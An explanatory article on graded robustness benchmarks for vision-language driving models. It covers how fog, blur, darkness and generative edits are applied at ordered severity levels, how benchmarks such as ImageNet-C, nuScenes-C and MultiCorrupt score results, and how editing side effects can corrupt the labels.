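# Graded robustness benchmarks for vision-language models in driving scenes

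## What is a graded driving-scene benchmark?

A graded driving-scene benchmark is a test for AI models that interpret pictures of the road. Testers show a model the same scene several times, adding a little more fog, darkness, blur or another difficulty each time, and record how its answers change.

One item from such a test might pair a photograph of a city street, taken through a car's windshield, with the question "How many cars are there?" The model answers the question for the original photograph, then for three copies that are identical except for fog added by a computer program. Visibility is about 600 meters in the first copy, 300 in the second and 150 in the third.

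In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) made copies of this kind from Cityscapes, a large collection of street photographs, and published them as Foggy Cityscapes, along with two foggier versions with visibility of 100 and 50 meters. Visibility here means the greatest distance at which at least 5 percent of the light from an object reaches the camera. Fog by definition reduces it to less than one kilometer. A later synthetic dataset, *SynFog* (2024), pairs each clear image with three foggy ones at the same 600, 300 and 150 meters. A Chinese national standard classes those ranges as heavy, thick and dense fog, so even the mildest copy in the example shows heavy fog.

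Photographs taken in real fog would make a less controlled test. Sakaridis and colleagues also collected 101 of these, but labeled only 33 of them finely. A model may do worse on such a set than on Cityscapes because of the fog, or because the streets, cameras and traffic are different. The foggy copies differ from the clear photographs only in the fog, so any drop in performance must come from the fog, and the labels for the clear photographs can be reused.

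In the example, the photograph as taken is the clean input, which serves as the baseline. A perturbation is any controlled change to the scene. Corruptions, such as fog, blur and darkness, are perturbations that degrade the image without changing the objects in it. A counterfactual edit, such as painting a pedestrian onto the crossing, changes one fact of the scene and keeps the rest. The three fogs are severity levels, which are steps on an ordered scale of strength for one perturbation. A benchmark is graded if it has such a scale. Many robustness benchmarks for driving don't, and instead draw the strength at random for each image or use a single setting throughout. These designs can show that fog worsens a model's performance, but not how much fog it takes to do so.

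### What the models do

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Typically, an image encoder turns the image into numerical vectors that roughly correspond to small patches of it. Another component converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, and both the patches and the question influence each piece. Even when the image is useless, the model can produce a fluent sentence about traffic, because it has learned from text what streets are usually like.

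In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) sort the questions in their driving benchmark, DriveBench, into four tasks. Perception questions are about the present scene, such as whether the van ahead is turning. Prediction questions are about where the van will go next, planning questions are about what the model's own vehicle should do in response, and behavior questions are about that vehicle's upcoming speed and steering. Some questions are multiple-choice and others are open-ended, and the model has to explain its answers. VLMs are attractive for driving largely because they can explain their decisions, whereas a conventional driving network outputs a steering command without giving reasons.

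A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output driving actions or a planned path, such as a list of the vehicle's positions over the next three seconds. A benchmark can test a VLA in the same way as a question-answering model, by adding fog to the scene level by level and measuring how the planned path changes.

### The grid of types and levels

The usual layout of these benchmarks comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, photographs that a classifier must assign to one of 1,000 classes, and corrupted them by algorithm. They called the result ImageNet-C. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

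- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog, brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severity levels, giving 75 corrupted versions of the whole validation set. The corruptions range from barely noticeable to strong enough to nearly destroy the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, since doing so would make a model look more robust than it was, and supplied four extra types for development.

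Seventy-five error rates are hard to compare, so they reduced the grid to one number, the mean corruption error. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for one type is

$$\mathrm{CE}_{c}^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet is an older classifier that serves as a yardstick. Dividing by its errors compensates for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others: fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does, and without the division the hard types would dominate the average.

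Invented figures for fog show how it works. The entries are error rates in percent.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum, levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| AlexNet | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 375 |

The corruption error is 250/375, or about 67 percent, but the model's advantage over AlexNet comes from its much lower error on clean images. Fog at level 5 raises both models' error by 50 points. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error from each level's error before summing. Here it is 150/150, or 100 percent, which means that fog adds as much error in total for this model as for AlexNet.

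Real models have shown a similar pattern. ResNet-50, released several years after AlexNet, had a corruption error of 66 for fog, 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur, and an mCE of 76.7. Its relative mCE was 105, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two generations, and that most of the apparent progress came from better accuracy on clean images.

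The formula also loses the order of the five levels, because it adds them together. In the invented example, a model with an error of 50 percent at every level would score 67, the same as the model whose error starts at 30 percent and ends at 70. Separate scores for each level preserve this difference. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested an object detector, a program that draws boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians, on the same three fogs as in the opening example. It used average precision, which rewards finding the objects and penalizes false finds. The detector scored 36.4 on the clean images, 30.2 at 600 meters, 25.1 at 300 and 18.7 at 150. It lost about a sixth of its score in the lightest fog and nearly half in the thickest. These scores are monotonic, meaning that performance never improves as the severity level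 rises. A benchmark's construction doesn't guarantee this, though one would expect it of any sensible model.

In the same year, Michaelis and colleagues extended the full grid to driving by applying all 15 corruptions at all five levels to Cityscapes. The detector that had scored 36.4 on clean images averaged 12.2 across the grid. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models*, then applied the idea to LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, by simulating fog and snowfall at light, moderate and heavy levels. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, review similar work on detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. This includes a suite by Dong et al. with 27 corruptions at five severities, which was used to create the benchmarks KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C.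 Benchmarks for driving VLMs followed from about 2025. DriveBench has 15 corruptions and counts each as one setting, while *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports the path error and collision rate of VLM-based planners for every corruption at every severity level. Outside driving, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested VLMs on general images with 49 types of perturbation. Some were applied at low, middle and high severity and others were either on or off, for a total of 133 settings.

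### When the right answer should change

Adding fog to a clean photograph of a street does not change the number of cars in it, so a good model should give the same correct answer to "How many cars are there?" for the foggy copies. For this question, fog is an answer-preserving perturbation.

Whether a perturbation preserves the answer depends on the question as well as the perturbation. If the question about the same four pictures is instead "Should the driver slow down?", the answer may well be no in clear air with an open road ahead. With visibility down to 150 meters it may be yes, depending on the car's speed, and at 50 meters it is yes on almost any road. Fog is answer-changing for this question, so a model that gives the same answer every time is making a mistake. The effect of a counterfactual edit also depends on the question. Adding a pedestrian to the crossing ahead changes whether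 the driver should brake but not the number of cars.

ImageNet-C covers only corruptions that leave the correct answer unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability that a classifier gives the original label to the corrupted image, averaged over corruptions. That suits a test of object names, because noise doesn't change which object is in the picture. They also built a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a classifier changes its prediction between successive, slightly different versions of one picture, whether or not the prediction was right. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, did so 15.6 percent of the time when the change was a slight rescaling. For counting cars, a low rate is desirable but not sufficient, since a model that answers "three" for every picture never changes its prediction. For the question about slowing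 down, a low rate could mean that the model keeps its answer when it should change it, which is the failure the test is meant to detect.

A benchmark builder can reuse the clean labels for answer-preserving questions, but for answer-changing ones, somebody has to decide the right answer at each level. A still photograph may not contain enough information to do this. For example, it does not show the car's speed.

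Thick enough fog makes even the counting question unreliable. The share of light that passes through fog falls exponentially with distance. By the equation that Sakaridis and colleagues use, light from a car 80 meters away reaches the camera at about 67 percent of its clear-air strength in the 600-meter fog, 20 percent in the 150-meter fog and less than 1 percent in the 50-meter fog. The inherited label for the 50-meter image still includes the car, although a person would probably not see it. A model that left the car out would be marked wrong for accurately describing what is visible. A better response is for the model to have low confidence in its answer. A benchmark can test for this by measuring calibration, the agreement between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right. As the fog thickens, a well-calibrated model's confidence falls about as fast as its accuracy.

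### Recorded scenes, blank images and design limits

All the tests described so far are open-loop, meaning that researchers score a model's outputs on recorded scenes, and the next image is the same whatever the model answers. In closed-loop testing, the outputs steer a vehicle, usually a simulated one, so a late turn changes what the model sees next and may lead to a second mistake. The difference matters especially for answer-changing perturbations. Open-loop tests of a planned path commonly measure its distance from the path the recorded car took. If fog is added to a recording from a clear day, a model that sensibly plans to slow down will deviate from the recorded path, and its error will increase.

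In a text-only baseline, the model is given the same question with no image or a blank one; Xie and colleagues use a fully black picture. This measures visual grounding, or how much an answer depends on what the image shows. Without it, a graded result can be ambiguous. If a model answers the counting question equally well at all three fog levels, it may have excellent vision, or it may be guessing from the wording of the question and the usual look of a street, which fog would not affect. If it scores just as high on the black image, guessing is much more likely.

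The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as certain roads, speeds, hours and kinds of weather. The ODD affects how to interpret the benchmark's levels. If the makers of a system rule out driving with visibility below 200 meters, then the copies at 600 and 300 meters test it within its domain. The copy at 150 meters is outside that domain, so it is useful mainly for testing whether the system detects that it should not be driving.

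## How are the perturbed scenes made?

Most builders start with existing labeled recordings. The usual choice is nuScenes, a collection of drives through Boston and Singapore. The recording cars carried six cameras, a LiDAR and several radars, and annotators drew a three-dimensional box around each vehicle and pedestrian. DriveBench uses nuScenes, and so does RoboDriveBench, which *RoboDriveVLM* introduced. BDD100K, a larger collection of dashcam videos from American cities, has only one camera view and no LiDAR.

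The base dataset limits what a benchmark can test. Adding fog can test how well a model reads stop signs in poor visibility only if the dataset contains stop signs. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) describes nuScenes as generally uneventful, with minimal signage. nuScenes also includes drives at night and in rain, so adding fog to every frame will put some of it on top of rain, and the "clean" baseline will contain bad weather too.

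For *SparseWAM*, a paper about a driving planner, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected some frames from which they could remove the car ahead and others into which they could put a pedestrian. They kept only daytime frames and searched the annotated boxes. A frame counted as car-following if a vehicle was 5 to 30 meters ahead and less than 1.5 meters to either side of the camera car's own line. It counted as open road if no annotated object was within 40 meters ahead and 3 meters to the side. They sampled 400 frames of each type.

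The builder then either applies the perturbation once and saves the results, or applies it each time a model loads an image. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for object detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR, uses the first method. Its conversion tool applies ten types of corruption to nuScenes, each at three ordered levels. Beemelmanns and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark for corrupting the data only at loading, which made it hard to use with other detection software.

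After a scene is perturbed, someone has to check that its labels are still correct. This takes more work with a generative image editor than with a fog filter, because only the editor can move a car.

Almost every perturbation uses random numbers, for instance to place a raindrop or a patch of glare. Benchmark builders fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence, so that every model is tested on the same images. In a graded benchmark, all severity levels of one image should also share a seed. Otherwise, a raindrop that covers a pedestrian at level 1 may land on the sky at level 3, and the model's score may rise by chance even though the perturbation is more severe.

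Finally, the builder releases the images, the code or both. Code takes less space, but a later version of an image library may produce slightly different pixels from the same seed, so saved images are the safer record of the models' inputs.

### Overlays on the pixels

The easiest method changes pixel values by a formula, regardless of what the image shows. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) made four corrupted variants of every clean image this way to test five models in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They fixed the random seed but drew a separate random strength for each image, so the benchmark is not graded.

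In their formulas, $I$ is the original image and $I'$ the corrupted one. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and $\mathcal{U}(a,b)$ stands for a random number between $a$ and $b$, with every value equally likely. Glare is a bright spot around a random point. A pixel at distance $\rho$ from that point gets the value

$$I' = \min\left(255,\ I + 255\,\alpha\, e^{-\rho^2/2r^2}\right)$$

The intensity $\alpha$ is drawn from $\mathcal{U}(1.0, 1.5)$ and the spot's radius $r$ from $\mathcal{U}(150, 300)$ pixels. Pixel values are capped at 255, and because $\alpha$ is at least 1, the center always turns white. At the strongest setting, even black pixels turn white within 270 pixels of the center, which makes a white disc more than half the height of a 1,600 × 900 pixel nuScenes image.

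Real glare comes from the sun, a headlight or a reflection, but this spot can appear in the middle of the asphalt. Its position also matters more than its strength, because a weak spot on a traffic light removes the only evidence for the answer, while a strong one on the sky may not affect the model.

The fog formula blends the image with a cloudy white pattern:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha \cdot 255 \cdot M$$

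Here $\alpha \sim \mathcal{U}(0.4, 0.8)$ is the opacity, and $M$ is a mask of smoothed random noise with values between 0 and 1. The mask makes the fog look patchy by varying how much white the formula adds to each pixel. The formula multiplies every pixel of the original image, near or far, by the same factor, $1-\alpha$. Where $M$ is close to 0, this darkens the picture, which daytime fog would not do.

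For motion blur, Mammen and colleagues convolve the image with a horizontal kernel $K$:

$$I' = I * K$$

The middle row of $K$ has $k$ entries, each equal to $1/k$, and the other entries are zero. Each pixel therefore becomes the average of $k$ neighbors in its row, where $k$ is a random whole number from 15 to 34. A distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide keeps at most half of its contrast with the background at $k = 24$, and about a third at $k = 34$. A stop line that runs across the picture hardly changes. The effect resembles the blur from a camera that swings quickly to one side. When a car drives straight ahead, the image instead smears outward from the point the car is heading toward, and nearby objects smear the most.

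Lens occlusion imitates dirt or water on the camera:

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + \mathrm{Blur}(I) \odot M$$

$M$ is now 1 inside two, three or four ellipses with random positions and orientations, and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the ellipses show a strongly blurred copy of the scene and the rest stays sharp. As with glare, the effect depends heavily on what the ellipses cover.

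The radius and kernel size are set in pixels, so the same setting corrupts a small image more than a large one. A 34-pixel blur spans about 2 percent of the width of a nuScenes frame but over 4 percent of an image half as wide.

Overlays need no information beyond the photograph, run on any dataset, and leave every object in place. They can also reproduce some faults exactly. Xie and colleagues include H.265 video compression among their 15 corruptions, and a program can produce the real defect because compression is itself a computation. Weather is harder to reproduce because its effect on a pixel depends on how far the object is from the camera.

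### Fog that depends on distance

A physical model of fog starts from the loss of light along the way to the camera. If fog removes a fraction $\beta$ of the light per meter, then over a very short stretch $dx$ the light falls by $\beta\,dx$ of its current value. Adding up these losses over a distance $d$ leaves the share

$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

The fog also scatters daylight into the camera, which brightens the picture. If $J$ is the pixel in clear air and $L$ is the brightness of the fog itself, the foggy pixel is

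$$I = J\,t + L\,(1-t)$$

Take two neighboring points at the same distance, such as a dark coat with brightness 40 and a wall with brightness 140. The term $L(1-t)$ is identical for both, so it cancels when one subtracts one from the other:

$$I_1 - I_2 = t\,(J_1 - J_2)$$

So $t$ is the share of contrast that remains. With $\beta = 0.02$ per meter, the difference of 100 between coat and wall shrinks to 82 at 10 meters and to 37 at 50 meters. An overlay with opacity 0.6 shrinks the same difference to 40 at any distance, if we ignore the patchiness of the mask.

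| Distance | Contrast left, physical fog ($\beta = 0.02$) | Contrast left, uniform overlay (opacity 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 40% |
| 25 m | 61% | 40% |
| 50 m | 37% | 40% |
| 100 m | 14% | 40% |
| 150 m | 5% | 40% |

The overlay matches real fog at about 46 meters, but it hides too much at shorter distances and too little at longer ones. A pedestrian 10 meters ahead loses more than half of their contrast, although real fog of this density would barely affect them. A truck at 100 meters keeps nearly three times as much contrast as it would in real fog. A model that misses the pedestrian in the overlay might notice them in real fog, and a model that plans early for the truck might be using contrast that real fog would have removed.

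Under the 5 percent definition of visibility, this is the 150-meter fog from the earlier example. Visibility is generally about $3/\beta$, because $e^{-3}$ is roughly 0.05.

The physical model needs a distance for every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues could compute distances for Cityscapes because its cameras recorded stereo pairs. The LiDAR in nuScenes has 32 beams and leaves most pixels without a measurement, so a builder has to fill the gaps by interpolation or with a neural network that estimates depth. Mistakes tend to occur at the edges of thin objects. If a pole is 10 meters away but the program assigns it the 50-meter distance of the wall behind it, the pole keeps 37 percent of its contrast instead of 82 percent.

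Even with perfect distances, the formula only describes fog that has the same density everywhere and is lit by the same daylight from every direction. At night, fog glows around headlights and street lamps, which a single value of $L$ can't reproduce. The other drivers also behave as they did on the clear day of the recording, with their lights off and at their usual speed.

Benchmarks with several sensors have to simulate the same weather for all of them. Beemelmanns and colleagues define fog by visibility, at 300, 150 and 50 meters, and convert the LiDAR fog parameters into camera fog parameters. For snow, they sample individual flakes as opaque spheres and calculate reflections from wet ground with an optical model.

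RoboDriveBench, which also has three ordered levels, perturbs each sensor separately. Its camera fog comes from an image library, with gray masks of 10, 30 and 50 percent, while its LiDAR fog comes from a physical simulation with parameter values of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. *RoboDriveVLM* describes this parameter as a visibility range, but the numbers make sense only as values of $\beta$, which would put visibility at about 600, 150 and 50 meters. At the hardest level, the LiDAR fog would leave 5 percent of contrast at 50 meters, while the camera's gray mask by itself would leave half. A planner that uses both sensors therefore receives inconsistent inputs, and a good result may show only that it relied on the camera.

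### Generative editing

To turn day into night or add a pedestrian, builders use generative editors, which produce a new image from a photograph and a written instruction. A formula that darkens a daytime photograph leaves the street lamps off and the sun's shadows on the road. It also can't add a convincing pedestrian.

Yang and colleagues used the image editor FLUX.2-klein-4B to make 400 pairs of original and edited images in each of four categories. They removed the vehicle ahead from car-following frames and added a pedestrian to open-road frames. For the other two categories, they changed car-following frames to night or to heavy rain. Each category has a single setting, so there are no severity levels. The pedestrian instruction begins "Add a pedestrian walking on the road in front of the camera", and all four instructions end by asking to keep the layout, the objects or everything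 else unchanged.

Two annotators then inspected every edited image. They checked that the edit was complete, that the road, the other road users and the camera's viewpoint were unchanged, and that the result looked like a photograph without visible defects. If an image failed, the team regenerated it with a new seed or replaced the original frame. The annotators rejected 1.82 percent of the initial edits, or about 29 of the 1,600.

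That is a low rate for an automatic editor, and the choice of frames probably helped. Placing a pedestrian on an empty road is easier than placing one between parked cars at a busy crossing. Replacing frames the editor couldn't handle would also have made the set slightly easier. The rate also covers only the mistakes the annotators noticed. A missing pedestrian is obvious, but few people would spot that a traffic light 80 meters away had changed color.

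These side effects occur because the editors regenerate every pixel, including those far from the requested change. An editor of this type converts the whole picture into a compact numerical representation, generates a new representation from that and the instruction, and turns the result back into pixels. Large shapes usually survive, but the representation may not preserve details that cover only a few pixels, which can include the digits on a speed sign or the color of a distant light.

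One remedy is to give the editor a mask that marks where to make the change. *HorizonWeaver* (Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor for driving scenes built around such a mask, called "LangMask". The program starts with a box around the object, converts an instruction such as "insert a white van" into a list of numbers, and writes that list into every pixel inside the box. If boxes overlap, it fills in the distant objects first, so that nearer ones overwrite them.

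They compared editors on single-object edits to images from nuPlan, another driving dataset. Each reference image was the original with only the edited object's region changed, so altering anything else would raise an editor's average pixel error.

| Editor | Mask | Average pixel error, whole image |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | no | 0.241 |
| Qwen | no | 0.158 |
| Bagel | no | 0.155 |
| UltraEdit | yes | 0.034 |
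| HorizonWeaver | yes | 0.030 |

The editors without masks had errors about five to eight times as large as HorizonWeaver's. Some of this difference may be harmless, since a slight shift in color or position across the whole frame also raises the error. Masks alone are not enough, since a version of HorizonWeaver that had masks but trained only on pairs of real photographs had an error of 0.185. Those pairs show the same street on different days with different traffic, so the model had probably learned to change more than the object in the box.

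A stricter approach is to give the editor only part of the image. To make training data, Soroco and colleagues cut out the region around an object, enlarged it, edited it and blended it back into the photograph. This leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, but if a removed car's shadow extends beyond the cutout, that part of the shadow remains.

Soroco and colleagues check these edits automatically with a VLM and a measure of image similarity. For a removed object, the VLM must no longer detect one, and the outlines in the region must pass a similarity test. For a vehicle, the direction the VLM reports must match the intended one. For a traffic light, the VLM must identify the new color, and the outlines must stay close to the original. They acknowledge that relying on a VLM for filtering can let in errors. A benchmark built this way would also lose the images that the checking model misreads,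 and other VLMs might misread those same images.

### When a label error looks like a model error

Suppose an image editor changes a street scene to night and also turns a distant red light green. The label from the original photograph is still "stop". A model that detects the green light and answers "continue" is right about the edited image, but the benchmark counts the answer as an error caused by darkness.

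Even a small share of such images can distort the results. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly both in daylight and at night. If the editor has changed the right answer in 5 percent of the night images but the benchmark still uses the original answers, the model's measured accuracy at night falls to about 86 percent. A reader would wrongly conclude that darkness makes the model less accurate.

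In a graded benchmark, wrong labels introduced by editing can produce a convincing decline in accuracy, because stronger edits tend to alter more of the scene. If 1, 3 and 9 percent of the labels are wrong at three levels, a model whose true accuracy does not change can show a smooth decline caused entirely by the editor, with scores of about 89, 87 and 82 percent.

A failed edit can make a model's correct answer look wrong. If the editor did not insert the pedestrian, a model that reports an empty road appears to have missed somebody. If the editor left the bumper of a removed car in the picture, a model that mentions a car appears to have invented one.

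Tests that compare a model's reactions to two images, without using a label, avoid the scoring problem but not the side effects of editing. Yang and colleagues measured how far each edit shifted an encoder's internal representation of the scene, as a fraction of the representation's original size. For DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, adding or removing road users shifted it by 0.30 on average, and night or rain by 0.69. For their own encoder, trained for planning, the figures were 0.74 and 0.52. They conclude that their encoder responds more to what matters for driving. This is plausible, but some of each shift may come from the editor redrawing the picture. A useful control would be to run the photograph through the editor with an instruction to change nothing, and compare the model's reaction to that copy with its reaction to the real edit.

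### Rendering in a simulator

A simulator can label its own scenes because it stores the position of every object it draws. Wei and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine, for most of the picture questions in DriveQA, their version of a driver's knowledge test. CARLA lacks most traffic signs, so they added 3D models of 220 American ones. For questions about right of way, they placed vehicles at random on each side of an intersection and varied their colors so that questions could identify them by color.

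Each image has a record of the camera's viewpoint, the distance to the sign and the type of sign. The weather and time of day also vary. All five are treated as scene settings, not severity levels.

A simulator could support a much finer scale. A builder can render the same frame with ten densities of fog, using exact distances for every pixel, or move a pedestrian from 40 meters away to 10 in equal steps. A written instruction to an image editor doesn't give this control, and the instruction Yang and colleagues used for pedestrians didn't specify a distance. The builder has to freeze the other traffic while changing the weather, or the vehicles may be in different places in the two pictures and the comparison will no longer be controlled.

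The weakness is that the pictures come from a game engine, and a model can score high on them but much lower on real photographs. Wei and colleagues trained a small VLM, Mini-InternVL, on DriveQA, after which it correctly identified between 91 and 97 percent of simulated signs in CARLA, depending on the category. Its accuracy was 69 percent on 1,303 real photographs from Mapillary, a collection of street images. GPT-4o, which they did not train on the simulated images, scored about 94 percent on simulated signs and 85 percent on the real ones. The real photographs contain a different mix of signs, some partly hidden, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of rendering alone.

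Labels from a simulator can still be as unfair as the one for the car hidden in 50-meter fog, because the simulator records a speed sign even when rain makes it unreadable. *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (2024) describes another driving test, which uses CARLA scenes in varied weather and at different times of day. Its builders classed images as low quality if the sign was missing or obscured by weather or another object.

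Discarding images whose signs are illegible is sensible for a test of traffic knowledge, but it would distort a graded benchmark. The heaviest fog level would lose the most images, and those left would have large, close signs. Accuracy at that level might then hold steady because the questions had become easier. A builder can avoid this by using only scenes whose signs stay legible at every level, or by keeping every scene and changing the correct answer to "cannot tell" once the sign is illegible. The second option requires deciding when a sign counts as illegible.

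## How are severity levels set, and what does a level mean?

Every corruption program has at least one setting for strength, such as the opacity of a fog layer or the length of a blur. To make severity levels, a benchmark builder picks a few values of that setting and numbers them in order. The numbers only rank strength within one corruption, so level 3 fog should be stronger than level 2 fog.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, picked three values, which they called easy, moderate and hard, for each of eight corruptions. They applied them to the validation images of nuScenes and named the resulting 866,736 images nuScenes-C. Xie and Kong later led the work on DriveBench too, but nuScenes-C is not a test for VLMs. It tests models that combine several camera views into an overhead picture of the road.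 The settings for seven of the corruptions are:

| Corruption | Setting | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | brightness adjustment | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Darkness | scale factor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fog | thickness, smoothness | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.5, 1.5 | 3.0, 1.4 |
| Snow | mean of the random noise (one of seven settings) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | radius, sigma | 15, 5 | 15, 12 | 20, 15 |
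| Camera crash | cameras lost, out of six | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Frame lost | chance of losing a frame | 2/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |

The weather settings have no unit that a driver or a weather service would recognize. A fog thickness of 3.0 doesn't correspond to any stated visibility. Snow is even harder to interpret, because not all of its seven settings consistently rise or fall as severity increases. The noise scale, for example, goes from 3 to 2 to 4.

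The steps between levels are also uneven. The three levels of camera crash remove two, four and five cameras, so a detector that loses 10 points for every missing camera would lose 20, 40 and 50 points. A chart with evenly spaced levels would wrongly make each further failure look less damaging.

Xie and colleagues chose levels that make the task harder without destroying performance entirely. This is sensible for comparing models, since a level at which every model scores zero can't show which is better. But it also means "hard" is the hardest setting at which the test was still informative, which may be much milder than the worst weather a car drives in.

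### How the benchmarks differ

| Benchmark | Source | Levels | How the builders set the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-C | Xie and colleagues | three, ordered | program settings that leave some performance intact |
| MultiCorrupt | Beemelmanns and colleagues | three, ordered | visibility for fog, snowfall rate for snow, mostly program settings for the rest |
| RoboDriveBench | *RoboDriveVLM* | three, ordered | presets and other settings of image libraries, separate settings for LiDAR |
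| VLM-RobustBench | Saxena and colleagues | three, ordered, for 42 types; on or off for 7 | settings chosen for VLMs |
| DriveBench | Xie and colleagues | one setting per corruption | strengths not stated |
| Test by Mammen and colleagues | Mammen and colleagues | none | random draw for each image |

DriveBench's image count implies that it has only one version of each image per corruption, so no image appears at several strengths of the same corruption. Each of its 200 keyframes (moments in a recording) has images from six cameras, which gives 1,200 clean images. One clean and 15 corrupted versions of each make 19,200, exactly the number of images that Xie and colleagues report. The strength may still vary from one image to another. The appendix mentions a severity setting for five corruptions, including motion blur and video compression, but lists no levels.

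Mammen and colleagues drew the opacity of each fog at random, so a score on their foggy images is an average over the whole range of opacities. If a benchmark's builder saved the drawn values, a researcher could group the images by opacity afterward. But each group would contain different scenes, which would account for some of the difference in scores.

The same severity level can mean very different amounts of corruption, even in benchmarks made from the same recordings. MultiCorrupt and nuScenes-C both brighten nuScenes images by raising the brightness value of each pixel. The three settings are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in MultiCorrupt and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in nuScenes-C. If the two programs apply the number in the same way, MultiCorrupt's mildest level is as bright as nuScenes-C's most severe.

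Snow may differ even more. MultiCorrupt sets its three snow levels at 5, 35 and 70 millimeters per hour. RoboDriveBench uses snowfall rates of 0.20, 1.5625 and 7.29 for its LiDAR data, with no unit given. If these are also millimeters per hour, its "hard" snow is only slightly heavier than MultiCorrupt's level 1. RoboDriveBench uses the same three numbers for rain. For snow in camera images, it uses presets 1, 3 and 5 of an image library, which are not linked to the LiDAR rates.

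Saxena and colleagues kept the corruption types from ImageNet-C but reset their strengths for VLMs, so "high" in VLM-RobustBench may not match level 5 in ImageNet-C. They also added three types of their own (text overlays, watermarks and borders), with levels ordered by how strong the change looks.

Severity levels can be based on four things: a physical quantity, the measured difference between the clean and corrupted images, human judgment or performance, and the performance of a reference model.

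### Physical units

Visibility in meters is the clearest example. It is about $3/\beta$, so a $\beta$ of 0.005 per meter gives about 600 meters, 0.01 gives 300 and 0.02 gives 150.

Whether 150 meters is a severe level depends on how fast the car is going. Suppose a car begins to brake 1.5 seconds after a hazard comes into view, and then loses 5 meters per second of speed every second, a plausible rate for firm braking on a wet road. At a speed of $v$ meters per second, it stops within

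$$d_{\text{stop}} = 1.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 5}$$

The stopping distance is 21 + 19 = 40 meters at 50 km/h (13.9 meters per second) and 50 + 111 = 161 meters at 120 km/h (33.3 meters per second). The car has to detect an obstacle at that distance to stop in time, so the useful figure is the share of its contrast the obstacle still has at that distance, $e^{-\beta d_{\text{stop}}}$.

| Fog | Visibility | Contrast left at 40 m (50 km/h) | Contrast left at 161 m (120 km/h) |
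|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.005$ | 600 m | 82% | 45% |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 300 m | 67% | 20% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 150 m | 45% | 4% |

Driving at 50 km/h in the thickest of these fogs is as demanding as driving at 120 km/h in the thinnest. In the 150-meter fog, a car going 120 km/h can't stop within the visible distance. If a VLM takes one more second to answer, the car travels another 14 meters before stopping at 50 km/h, or another 33 meters at 120 km/h. In MultiCorrupt's densest fog, where visibility is 50 meters, even a car going 50 km/h has little margin, because only about 9 percent of the contrast remains at 40 meters.

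A reader can make this calculation for any road and any brakes if the builder states the visibility, but not if the builder states only a fog thickness, such as 3.0.

Darkness can also be measured in a physical unit, the photographer's stop, with each stop halving the light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) use stops in *AegisBench*, a test outside driving in which detectors search drone images for missing people. Its three low-light levels let through 33, 13 and 4.5 percent of the light, a loss of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops. They compare the darkest level to dim dusk. They chose the levels to run from mild to severe and did not fit them to measurements from real disasters.

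A darkness setting can be ambiguous without its unit. For example, the hard level in nuScenes-C has a scale factor of 0.3. If the factor applies to the light itself, the loss is 1.7 stops. If it applies to the stored pixel values, the loss is 3.8 stops, under the common convention that light is proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2.

Physical units have limits as a severity scale. A stated visibility is only as accurate as the simulation behind it, and a fog filter with bad depth estimates can produce the wrong contrast for the labeled visibility. Video compression has no comparable physical unit, although its encoder setting is at least a standard one. Meters of visibility also can't be converted to stops of exposure, so a physical scale can't show that a fog level and a darkness level are equally hard.

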